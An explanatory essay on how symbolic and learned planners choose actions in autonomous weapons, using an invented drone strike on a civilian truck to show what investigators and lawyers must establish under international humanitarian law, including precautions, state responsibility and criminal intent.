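# Symbolic and learned planning in robots, and explaining a weapon's decision after an attack

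## What a robot's planner does and why an investigator needs to understand it

A planner is the part of a robot's software that chooses the robot's next action or sequence of actions. In a warehouse robot it picks the shelf to drive to, and in a drone it picks the route. Engineers build planners in two main ways. A symbolic planner searches over facts, rules and action descriptions written by people. A learned planner chooses actions using numerical parameters fitted in training to data or to the results of trial and error. Many robots combine the two.

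Usually only the engineers who maintain a planner care how it reached a choice, but outsiders also care when the robot is a weapon that has carried out an attack. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a group of government experts that meets in Geneva, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks. An engagement is a single use of force by a weapon against a target. The draft is not legally binding, and in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty mandate* (2026).

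Definitions of this type include some old weapons. Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun, has searched for, tracked and fired on airborne threats since 1980 (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Landmines also fit. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the usual definition covers both purely mechanical weapons and the most sophisticated AI, and both transparent and opaque systems. An investigator therefore learns very little from the word "autonomous" about how a particular weapon came to strike a particular object, and has to trace the decision through the machine to find out.

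### From the sensor to the weapon

Every physical machine that acts autonomously senses, decides and acts, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Sensors such as cameras and radar collect raw data, which software then interprets. In a weapon, the crucial part of that software is the classifier, which labels what the sensors detect and gives each label a score. The planner uses the labels and scores, along with information such as the machine's position and orders, to choose an action. Motors or hydraulic cylinders carry out the action by moving end-effectors, the parts that exert force on the world. SIPRI's list of end-effectors includes wheels, legs, wings, grippers and weapons. In the software, releasing a weapon is the same type of output as turning left.

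Labelling an object and deciding what to do about it are separate steps, even when both happen within a fraction of a second. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) says that Israel's Iron Dome first detects an object by radar, then decides whether it is a viable target from features such as its direction and speed. Such a system can choose a bad response to an object it has labelled correctly, or a response that would be sensible if its label were not wrong.

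A classifier's errors can look very odd to people. SIPRI stresses that they differ from human errors because classifiers find mathematical relationships in data. It cites a 2014 experiment in which a change invisible to the human eye made image software relabel a lion as a library, and a 2015 experiment in which software assigned familiar labels, with over 99 per cent confidence, to images that no person could recognise. Researchers constructed those images on purpose, so the results are weak evidence of how often classifiers err in ordinary use, but they show that a classifier can assign high confidence to a label even when the image looks nothing like that object to a person.

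### What people decide before launch

People make much of the decision before the machine moves. Sari describes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons match what their sensors detect against a target profile that people have prepared, rather than defining their own sets of targets. In a shorter essay, *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), he writes that before launch, people necessarily choose the criteria that define a category of targets, build the profile and set the level of confidence that a match must reach.

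The Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, shows how targeting work can be divided between people and a weapon. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are proper targets, assemble the library and set the confidence required for a match, and the weapon then finds the particular radar to attack.

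Even with this much human input, a weapon can fit the government experts' description of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations session transcript, a system fits if people set a class of targets and the system itself determines which objects in that class to engage.

Sari's list should also include the goal of the mission, the area and the training data. The people who make these choices may never meet. An officer might draw the area's boundary on the morning of the flight, while an engineer may have picked the training images years earlier, in another country, without thinking of it as a targeting decision. If the images contain no civilian vehicles of a certain shape, that omission can matter as much as anything the officer did.

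### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are fictional. A commander authorises an uncrewed aircraft to destroy a radar vehicle in a set area. The aircraft hits a civilian truck carrying a telephone mast. Its classifier had given the truck a score of 0.91 for "radar vehicle", above the threshold of 0.85. The planner could choose to strike, look again or withdraw.

The score of 0.91 is the output of a calculation, and it may not mean there was a 91 per cent chance that the object was a radar vehicle. Only tests on many known objects could show whether those that score around 0.91 are radar vehicles about 91 times in 100.

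Raising the threshold reduces false identifications but causes the system to miss more real targets. A threshold of 0.95 would have excluded this truck and, presumably, some real radar vehicles. The people who set the threshold had to decide how many real radar vehicles they were willing to miss.

When an aircraft strikes a truck that its classifier mistook for a radar, an investigator needs to find out why the truck scored 0.91 and why the planner, given that score, preferred striking to looking again. The score was above the threshold, so the planner could strike, but it could also look again. A different planner with the same score might have circled for another view. The answers to the two questions may lead to different people. A bad score may trace back to whoever assembled the training data. A planner's choice to strike when it could easily have looked again traces back to whoever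 wrote its rules or designed its training, and possibly to whoever approved it.

### Symbolic and learned planning

A symbolic planner represents the world as a set of facts, such as that an object is inside the permitted area. For each action, people have written down its effects and its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the planner may use it. The planner searches for one or more actions that lead from the present facts to the goal. This is more than a simple if-then rule, such as the one SIPRI attributes to a landmine, which detonates if the weight on it is between two limits and compares no alternatives. In the invented aircraft, the preconditions for a strike might be that the object is inside the area and that its score reaches 0.85. An investigator with access can read these preconditions because people wrote them down, though they may be foolish.

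A learned planner follows a policy, which maps situations to actions and consists of numerical parameters, often millions of them. In reinforcement learning, the planner learns by trial and error. Developers let it act many times, usually in simulation, and after each outcome it receives a reward, a number for how good the outcome was. Training adjusts the parameters to favour actions with a high value, meaning the total future reward expected from them. SIPRI notes that the developers never present the desired outcome itself to the machine. They do, however, decide what earns a reward. Suppose they gave the invented aircraft a large reward for each radar vehicle destroyed and a small penalty for every minute in the air. Training could then lead it to favour striking over looking again, although nobody had written that preference down.

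A weapon may use machine learning to recognise targets but not to plan. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and matches its seeker's data against them, but its users define the policy for engaging secondary targets, as the Lieber Institute essay explains. In 2017 SIPRI wrote that machine learning in weapon systems had not got beyond experimental research, but Sari presents the SPICE-250 as a fielded system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in software that advises commanders, from elaborate hand-made decision trees in the 1970s towards training on data. When an official says after a strike that "the AI" made a mistake, investigators should first ask which components, if any, used machine learning.

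### Why a decision can be hard to see into

Opacity here means that a given person cannot find out why a system did what it did, so it depends on the person as well as the machine. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Her examples, such as spam filters and credit scoring, are civilian, but the same distinctions apply to weapons with little difficulty.

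Secrecy is probably the first obstacle an outside investigator meets. The manufacturer of the hypothetical aircraft may refuse to hand over its code, and the state may classify the flight records. Secrecy also limited Wood and colleagues' survey of military AI, in which they had to extrapolate from public information for the more secret systems. This obstacle can exist even when the machine itself is easy to understand, and a court order or a cooperative government can remove it.

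Lack of expertise is a different problem, which can be solved by hiring an engineer. A judge given every line of a symbolic planner's rules may not understand them, but an engineer could read them in an afternoon and explain them.

Complexity remains an obstacle even when the investigator has full access and good engineers. They can look at every parameter in the classifier and still be unable to explain, in terms a person could follow, why it gave this truck a score of 0.91. SIPRI uses the phrase "black box" for such systems, whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal process they cannot easily understand. Burrell ties this form of opacity to machine learning. Very large collections of hand-written rules can also get hard to follow, although a reader can at least check any single rule. If a manufacturer calls its product a black box, an investigator should find out which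 of these obstacles it means, because a court order won't help if the problem is complexity, nor will a better mathematician if it is secrecy.

William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, thinks an AI's decision can be harder to investigate than a soldier's. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he argues that investigators can identify and understand a human decision-maker's errors, whereas with AI it may be impossible to discover in time, or at all, what went wrong, and then nobody can learn from the error promptly or allocate responsibility for it. *Warfare* suggests that machines may be more transparent than soldiers. It cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. This doesn't fully answer Boothby, because the figures concern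 whether people would report an incident, and he is concerned with whether anyone can understand it. If an aircraft records everything, the recording will show that it struck a truck but may not show why.

### Explaining a system, explaining a strike, justifying a strike

Engineers can explain how the hypothetical aircraft works in general: the classifier scores objects, the planner compares its options, and the aircraft does not strike an object that scores below 0.85. This explanation also applies to flights on which nothing went wrong. To explain a particular strike, an investigator needs to know what the sensors recorded that day, how the classifier scored other possible labels, which software version was running, and why the planner ranked striking above looking again. Being able to reconstruct a decision from such records is called traceability.

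Feeding the same inputs to the same software will usually reproduce the robot's choice, but some planners pick at random between solutions, so identical inputs can lead to different actions. SIPRI reports that designers of safety-critical systems, including weapons, rarely use such methods for this reason.

Test results do not explain a system's decisions either. Boothby asks whether good performance in tests can stand in for an explanation, since a system may reach right answers for wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. Suppose the classifier in the invented case had learned to respond to any tall metal structure on the back of a truck. It would have passed every trial that included no telephone masts. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out two demands, that AI should do what people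 expect of it and that it should do so for intelligible reasons, and testing mostly addresses the first.

A justification gives grounds for thinking that a decision was right or lawful, whereas an explanation gives its causes. "The score was 0.91 and the threshold was 0.85" is part of an explanation, but it doesn't justify the decision until someone has defended the threshold. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, also has its own tests for the people who planned the attack.

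A justification can also be mistaken for an explanation. After the strike, an official might say that intelligence reports had placed a radar vehicle on that road. That may be true, and it may have been reasonable to rely on the reports, but they did not cause the planner's choice if it never received them. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision, however reasonable another account sounds. If the aircraft had struck a real radar vehicle because of the tall metal structure on its back, the strike might well have been lawful and would probably not have been investigated, but the faithful explanation would have been just as alarming.

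## What a lawyer has to establish after an engagement

A lawyer investigating the hypothetical strike on the telephone truck has to determine whether the attack violated IHL, and then whether a state, a person or a company is legally responsible for it. An attack can violate IHL even if nobody committed a crime, and civilian deaths alone do not prove a violation.

Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By April 2010, 169 states had joined it, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian organisation from which the Conventions originated. Israel and the United States have not joined. However, the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites the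 same core rules as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

These rules bind people. The ICRC insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, although some supporters of autonomous weapons describe the machine as making a decision. The lawyer has to find out what the weapon's planner chose and why, but she judges the choices of the people who planned, approved and launched the attack.

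### The moment that counts

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. With a rifle, the decision to fire and the violence are a moment apart. Suppose the commander launched the invented aircraft at 9.00 and it struck the truck at 10.40. In the ICRC's view, the attack began at 9.00, when the aircraft stopped needing a human to select and engage targets. It argues that only people can assess whether an attack is lawful, and that no person is choosing the target after activation. It also points to a treaty on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

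Others disagree about when an attack begins, as the ICRC acknowledges, and about whether several strikes by one weapon make up a single attack. If the attack on the truck began only at 10.40 and nobody was watching, the lawyer would still have to go back to the launch to find a human decision. If an operator was following a video feed at 10.40 and could have stopped the strike, the lawyer would also have to judge his conduct.

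Under the ICRC's reading, the commander has to be satisfied at 9.00 that every strike the aircraft might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in the area and throughout the flight. Taken literally, this would rule out every classifier, because they all sometimes err. But the ICRC limits the requirement to changes in circumstances that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable, so much of the argument in a real case would probably be about what was foreseeable.

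The lawyer judges people on what they knew, or should have known, at the time. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of devastating northern Norway without military necessity. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges accepted that he had made an honest mistake, given the facts as they appeared to him.

This standard doesn't excuse a careless commander. If he never found out what the classifier tends to confuse with radars, hitting a real radar by luck doesn't make the launch lawful. Nor can he easily plead ignorance of a test report his staff had on file. The ICRC expects commanders to use information from all sources reasonably available to them and to do everything feasible to get the information they need.

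### Whether the target was lawful

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

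A military radar meets the first condition by its nature. A truck with a telephone mast is normally civilian, but if the enemy army was sending orders through the mast, that use could have made the truck a military objective. The lawyer therefore needs to know who was using the mast that morning and what the commander had heard about it. Under the Protocol, if there is doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, attackers must presume that it is civilian.

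Hitting a civilian object by mistake does not automatically violate these rules. An attacker violates them by directing an attack at the object or by attacking indiscriminately, for instance with a weapon that he cannot direct at a specific military objective. In an example close to the invented case, the ICRC argues that launching an autonomous weapon against troop carriers is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a strike, or does not know what else could trigger one.

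The best evidence on this point is the classifier's error rate and a count of what was in the area. Suppose tests had shown that 90 per cent of radar vehicles score above the threshold and only 1 per cent of civilian trucks do. If the area contains 300 civilian trucks and two radar vehicles, and the aircraft sees them all, it will on average flag three trucks (300 × 0.01) and 1.8 radar vehicles (2 × 0.9). More than 60 per cent of the objects it is ready to strike are then civilian. A commander who knew the test results and the traffic could have worked this out before the launch. The same aircraft would not raise this problem over an empty desert, because there would be no civilian trucks to flag.

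The reason for this score matters less here. If the classifier reacted to the mast, that explains the strike, but it counts against the commander only if somebody had told him about this weakness or he should have discovered it.

The Protocol gives no percentage for how sure an attacker must be. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) argues against treating the required certainty as a particular threshold, partly because targeting doesn't work that way in practice. A classifier setting fixed at 0.85 for every flight is such a threshold. It may still be lawful, but someone should have considered whether it was high enough for this area and this mission. If an engineer chose 0.85 at the factory and nobody reviewed it afterward, that is evidence against the people who planned the attack.

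### Whether the expected civilian harm was excessive

Article 51 also prohibits attacks in which the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a lawyer cannot establish from a count of the dead whether an attack broke this rule, although the count may suggest that somebody made the forecast carelessly.

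The commander of the invented aircraft had to weigh the expected advantage of destroying a radar vehicle against harm to people nearby and reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power because the blast cut a cable. This is difficult when he does not know where the strike will happen or what will be nearby. The ICRC concludes that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage in any strike that might occur, and that users can ensure this only by strictly limiting the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

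There is a long-running dispute about which military advantage counts. States including Australia, France and the United Kingdom hold that an attacker should assess the advantage of the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for related strikes. For example, if several weapons attack radars to open the way for a raid on an air-defence system, the lawyer may consider what each strike contributes to the raid. The user has to justify unrelated strikes separately, even when one weapon carries out all of them.

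It is less clear whether the comparison should include the harm to the truck's driver. The aircraft aimed at his truck, so he was not a bystander near a radar, and one can treat the harm to him purely as a matter of target identification. But if tests had predicted that one strike in twenty would hit a civilian vehicle, the planners expected this kind of harm, in the ordinary sense of "expected", and it would be odd to leave it out.

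Most of the evidence for all this comes from people: the human planners' estimate of civilian harm, the intelligence they used, and the order that stated the mission's purpose. That estimate should include the error rate. The machine's reasons are relevant mainly if its planning software calculated the expected harm, in which case the lawyer needs the inputs and the weight the software gave them.

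### Whether people took feasible precautions

Article 57, the primary source for Queguiner's list of precautions, begins with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least.

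"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and lawyers still argue about what that requires. An ICRC casebook lists some of the factors, including the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, the proximity of civilians and the protection of the attacker's own forces.

Much depends on whether the invented aircraft could have looked again. The flight log would show how much fuel it had and whether anyone was firing at it, and the video might show whether the truck was about to disappear into a tunnel. If the truck was parked and the aircraft had forty minutes of fuel, another pass would have had almost no drawback. The safety of the attacker's own forces is also a weak excuse when the aircraft has no crew, though whatever the radar was guiding may have endangered soldiers on the ground.

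The planner's reasons matter more here than under the other rules. It may have ranked striking above looking again because its training penalised every minute in the air. In that case, nobody weighed the time saved against the risk to civilians that morning. Article 57 refers to those who plan or decide upon an attack, which may not cover the engineer who designed the training. The lawyer has to establish whether the people who planned the attack knew about this preference, and whether they could have overridden it by requiring a second look.

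A commander may reply that the weapon had safeguards, or that it was too fast for anyone to intervene. In the ICRC's view, technical features such as automatic deactivation do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions, and choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander for omitting a precaution that another method would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone was at the same base, and its pilot would have recognised a telephone mast, the lawyer has to find out why the commander sent the autonomous aircraft instead.

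### State responsibility

If the lawyer concludes that the planners broke Article 57 because they could easily have required a second look, the state is usually the simplest party to hold responsible. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general test in 2001. The conduct must be attributable to the state and must breach one of its international obligations.

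Armed forces are organs of the state, and Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Unit records showing who launched the aircraft will normally prove attribution. A state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons* reports that in 2019 the UN's expert group adopted the principle that people cannot transfer accountability to machines.

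Enemy interference can affect whether the launching state is responsible for a strike. If the enemy took control of the aircraft, the strike may not have been the state's conduct. If the enemy only fed false signals to the aircraft's sensors, the strike is still the state's conduct, but the state may not have breached its obligations unless its forces should have foreseen the deception. The aircraft's records of sensor inputs and incoming commands could be decisive in such a case.

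To establish a breach, the lawyer uses her findings about the target, the expected harm and the precautions. She generally does not need to prove that anyone had a criminal state of mind, which makes this route much easier than a prosecution. The known error rate and any orders that ignored it can be strong evidence of a breach. A breach would be harder to establish if the weapon malfunctioned in a way that no reasonable testing could have revealed, because the people involved may then have done everything the law required. She may still find another breach, for instance if the state skipped its weapon review.

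### Individual criminal responsibility

A prosecutor has to prove what was in a particular person's mind. *Warfare* describes a common objection to autonomous weapons, that a machine has no guilty mind, so criminal law can no longer encourage responsible use. It replies that a human operator still decides to use the weapon in present systems. This identifies someone to investigate but does not show that the operator committed a crime.

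Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), war crimes in wars between states include intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive incidental harm. The Protocol's rule on excessive harm does not include the word "clearly", so an attack can be unlawful without meeting the criminal standard.

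Article 30 also requires intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends conduct if he means to engage in it. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

The commander of the hypothetical aircraft meant to destroy a radar vehicle. If he believed that the aircraft would strike nothing else, he did not intend to attack a civilian truck. His failure to require a second look may have been careless, but carelessness doesn't satisfy Article 30.

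Suppose a commander knows that the aircraft sometimes hits civilian trucks and launches it anyway. Many legal systems would call this recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, and its judges held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. ICC judges have disagreed about a related idea, in which the accused foresees a consequence as possible and accepts it. One chamber held in 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, that this was enough under Article 30, but another chamber rejected that view in 2009. The appeals judges in Lubanga's case required virtual certainty in 2014.

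Suppose each flight has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a strike on a civilian vehicle, which is far below virtual certainty. If the commander approves 100 flights, and the flights are independent, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. He can be practically sure that the campaign will hit a civilian vehicle while expecting each single flight not to. A charge would normally concern a particular attack, so a court would have to decide whether his knowledge about the whole campaign is enough. A prosecutor who needed to prove only recklessness could probably avoid this problem.

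Evidence of intent and knowledge comes from human conduct, such as orders, messages, briefings and testimony. The error rate helps only if the prosecutor can connect it to the accused, perhaps through his signature on a test report. The machine's reasons are usually weak evidence of his state of mind. They would matter a great deal if somebody had deliberately put telephone trucks into the target profile, because the profile would then be evidence of intent.

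### Command responsibility

A commander who orders a criminal attack is responsible for his own act. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers a commander who fails to control forces that commit crimes. The prosecutor has to prove that he had effective command or authority over those forces, and that he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to commit them. The prosecutor also has to prove that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes or to submit the matter to the competent authorities. The crimes must have resulted from his failure to exercise proper control.

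A commander's rank alone does not prove effective control. The prosecutor would look for evidence that people obeyed his orders and that he could discipline them, such as message logs and personnel files. To prove knowledge, she would look for reports of earlier strikes on civilian vehicles and find out who received them. The "should have known" standard is lower than the one in Article 30, so an unread report can matter here in a way that it might not if he were charged with ordering an attack.

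The measures must be ones the commander could have taken. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, largely because the majority found that the trial judges had wrongly assessed the measures he took. In a case about the hypothetical aircraft, the prosecutor might have to show that a commander had the power to ground the fleet or restrict where it flew.

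Article 28 first requires a crime by the commander's forces. If the crew honestly expected the aircraft to hit a radar, no subordinate may have committed a crime, and the aircraft cannot commit one. A court could hardly treat the aircraft as a member of the forces, since the commander cannot punish it or refer it to a prosecutor. This is one source of the argument that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility.

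### Developers and manufacturers

The Rome Statute contains no separate offence of making a defective weapon. The ICC can try only natural persons, so it could hear a case against an engineer but not against a company. To convict the engineer of assisting a war crime under Article 25, a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody else committed or attempted the crime and that the engineer helped for the purpose of facilitating it. A person who chose training images years before the flight, without thinking about any particular attack, is very unlikely to meet that test.

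A civil claim for compensation is more plausible, though national laws differ considerably. The claimant typically has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so the reasons for the machine's decision are central. A classifier that gives high scores to any vehicle with a tall metal structure may be defective, but the claimant also has to show that this truck scored 0.91 because of its mast. A high overall error rate might show that the product fell short of what the manufacturer had promised, but it would not prove what caused this strike.

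Military manufacturers may have a further defence. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not get out through the escape hatch. The United States Supreme Court ruled that contractors are protected from liability for some design defects if they show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment conformed to them, and that they warned the government about dangers that they knew about but the government did not. To overcome this defence, a claimant would need contracts and internal correspondence as well as an analysis of the classifier.

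Dividing responsibility among many people is difficult in any court. The International Bar Association article lists programmers, multiple hardware and software systems, and civilian and military personnel. It also quotes Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School, who thinks holding an operator responsible could be legally challenging and arguably unfair. Before anyone argues about blame, the lawyer can at least record who controlled each choice, including the training data, the threshold and the area.

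### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and bring them before a court. Article 87 of the Protocol obliges commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches. International law has less detail about how to investigate, and states' practices vary widely. The ICRC's *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL* address this problem. They came out of a five-year project that the Geneva Academy began in 2014 and the ICRC joined in 2017.

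The 16 guidelines cover topics from first recording information and identifying incidents that need investigating to the structure and procedures of investigative bodies. They are guidance rather than a treaty, and they allow for differences between military legal systems. The ICRC says investigations serve to secure respect for the law, prevent further violations and enable redress for victims.

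The early stages are easy to neglect when the weapon is autonomous, because no pilot comes back to report that the radar looked odd. The unit may count the truck as a destroyed radar and never open an inquiry, so somebody has to compare the aircraft's images with other information after the strike. Somebody also has to preserve the logs and the exact software version before an update overwrites them.

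Armed forces commonly use criminal investigations for suspected war crimes and administrative inquiries for other incidents. For the truck, an administrative inquiry might be more useful, because the most likely failings are that nobody reconsidered the threshold or tested the system on this type of truck, and neither requires criminal intent. The result also affects later cases, since a commander who has a report that telephone trucks can score above 0.85 cannot claim to be surprised if the aircraft strikes another.

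The ICRC's position paper does not cover accountability, but its standard for using a weapon is relevant to an investigation. The ICRC argues that using a weapon amounts to blind firing and cannot comply with IHL if the weapon's design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output. A manufacturer might tell the investigator that nobody can explain the score of 0.91. If nobody could have explained such scores before the launch either, that answer is, on the ICRC's view, evidence that the launch was unlawful.

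A state could reply that extensive tests allowed it to predict the weapon's effects, and that it did not need to explain each score. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, and it wants a treaty that expressly prohibits unexplainable weapons. Until states settle this, an investigator has a stronger case if she can show that the people who launched the aircraft lacked adequate test results, because without those results they could neither explain nor predict the weapon's behaviour.

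### Facts and likely sources

| Legal question | Fact needed | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Was the target a military objective? | What the object was, who was using it and what the planners believed about it | Wreckage, witnesses, aircraft images, intelligence files |
| Was the attack indiscriminate? | How often the classifier mistakes similar civilian objects for targets, and how many were in the area | Test reports, target profile, traffic and population data |
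| Was the expected civilian harm excessive? | The harm and military advantage that the planners forecast, or should have forecast | Civilian harm estimate, mission order, maps, error rates |
| Did people take feasible precautions? | Whether a second look, a cancellation or another weapon was practicable, and why the planner preferred to strike | Flight and communication logs, planner rules or training objective, list of available weapons |
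| Is the conduct attributable to the state? | Who launched the aircraft and whether the enemy interfered with it | Unit records, command logs, raw sensor data |
| Did the state breach an obligation? | Which rule on attacks, or which other duty, its forces or officials failed to follow | Findings on the questions above, weapon review file |
| Did an individual act with intent and knowledge? | What the accused meant to strike and what he knew about likely errors | Orders, messages, briefings, signed test reports, testimony |
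| Did a commander have effective control? | Whether the forces obeyed him and whether he could discipline them | Orders and replies, personnel and disciplinary files |
| Did the commander know of crimes by his forces, or should he have known? | Which warnings and incident reports reached him or his staff | Incident reports, distribution lists, meeting notes |
| Did the commander fail to prevent or punish them? | Which measures were in his power and which he took | Grounding orders, restrictions on flights, referrals to prosecutors |
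| Is a developer or manufacturer liable? | Whether a defect caused this strike, and whether the company met the specifications and gave warnings | Analysis of the classifier and planner, training data, contracts, company correspondence |
| Did the state investigate properly? | When it learned of possible civilian harm, what it preserved and who examined it | Post-strike assessment, evidence records, inquiry file |

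## How a symbolic planner chooses an action

Whether anyone failed to take feasible precautions before the truck strike may depend on why the aircraft's planner ranked striking above looking again. If the planner is symbolic, it ranked the two actions by searching a written description of the situation, and an engineer who has that description can repeat the search on paper.

### The written problem

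A symbolic planner's problem description consists of the facts that hold at the start, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. This format goes back to STRIPS, a program from the Stanford Research Institute that looks for a sequence of actions leading from an initial model of the world to one in which it can prove the goal (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). Many planners now read their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) defined for the first international planning competition. Drew McDermott, who chaired the group, wanted the language to express "physics, not advice", meaning what each action does to the world, not when it would be wise to use it.

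A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file lists the types of object, the possible facts and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting facts and the goal. In a weapon, an error in either file can cause a bad strike. Engineers would probably write the domain file long before any mission, while the task file would combine the commander's orders with facts that software derives from the sensors during the flight.

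In the simplest version, a state *s* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), a set add(*a*) of facts that it makes true, a set del(*a*) of facts that it makes false, and a cost c(*a*). The planner may use the action only if *s* contains everything in pre(*a*). The new state is then

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

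or the old facts without the deleted ones, plus the added ones. Many planners also allow a precondition that some fact be false. A plan is a sequence of actions, each usable in the state that the previous one produces, which ends in a state that satisfies the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, give a slightly more general definition, in which a variable can have more values than true and false.

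### Searching forward

A forward-search planner starts from the initial state, works out the state that each available action would produce, and puts these states in a queue. It then takes a state from the queue and checks whether the goal holds. If not, it adds the states that each action available there would produce to the queue and repeats the process. It also records which action led to each state, so when it reaches the goal, it can trace the actions back to the initial state to recover the plan.

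The order in which a planner takes states from the queue makes a great difference. The best-known rule is A* (pronounced "A star"), from Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. It always takes the state with the lowest value of

f(*s*) = g(*s*) + h(*s*),

where g is the cost of getting from the start to *s*, and h, the heuristic, is an estimate of the cost still to come. The three men worked on Shakey, an early mobile robot. According to the encyclopedia article *A\* search algorithm*, Nilsson first proposed a method for Shakey that used only the estimated distance to the goal, and Raphael suggested adding the cost from the start.

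Suppose the fictional aircraft can reach its search area either along the coast or through a valley. The coast is 4 minutes away, and the area is another 5 minutes from there. The valley is 3 minutes away, but the area is another 9 minutes from there. The planner has not yet computed the second leg of either route, so it estimates it from the straight-line distance, which gives 4 minutes from the coast and 7 from the valley. The coast has f = 4 + 4 = 8 and the valley has f = 3 + 7 = 10, so the planner explores the coast first. It finds that this route reaches the area in 9 minutes. Nothing remains to estimate, so f = 9. This is lower than the valley's 10, so the planner stops searching and chooses the coast.

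The planner didn't need to work out how long the valley route takes, because if the heuristic never overestimates, no route through the valley can take less than 10 minutes. Computer scientists call such a heuristic admissible, and with one, A* always returns a plan that takes the least time, if it finishes. A heuristic that overestimates can make A* return a slower plan. If the estimate from the coast had been 9 minutes, the coast would have had f = 13, and the planner would have returned the 12-minute valley route.

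In this field, a plan is "optimal" if no other plan has a lower cost according to the actions, costs and facts written in the planner's files. The coastal route is still optimal when there is a storm over the coast if nobody recorded the storm in the files. An official who says after a strike that the aircraft chose the optimal action is making a claim about what the files contained.

Many planners give up this guarantee for speed. In greedy best-first search, the planner ignores g and takes whichever state appears closest to the goal. Its heuristic often comes from solving an easier version of the problem. The FF heuristic, for example, assumes that actions never make a fact false, so an aircraft that flew from its base to the coast would count as being in both places. The planner then uses the length of a plan for the easier problem as its estimate for the original problem.

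### The planner's choice in the invented case

The invented aircraft's goal is "target destroyed". A strike requires the facts "radar vehicle" and "inside area", and that no person has been detected. Looking again requires only "inside area" and adds the fact "seen twice". Each action costs 1.

The software compares the classifier's score with a single threshold before passing the result to the planner. Because the score of 0.91 is above the threshold of 0.85, the software adds "radar vehicle" to the list of true facts and discards the number. Scores of 0.86 and 0.99 would have produced the same fact.

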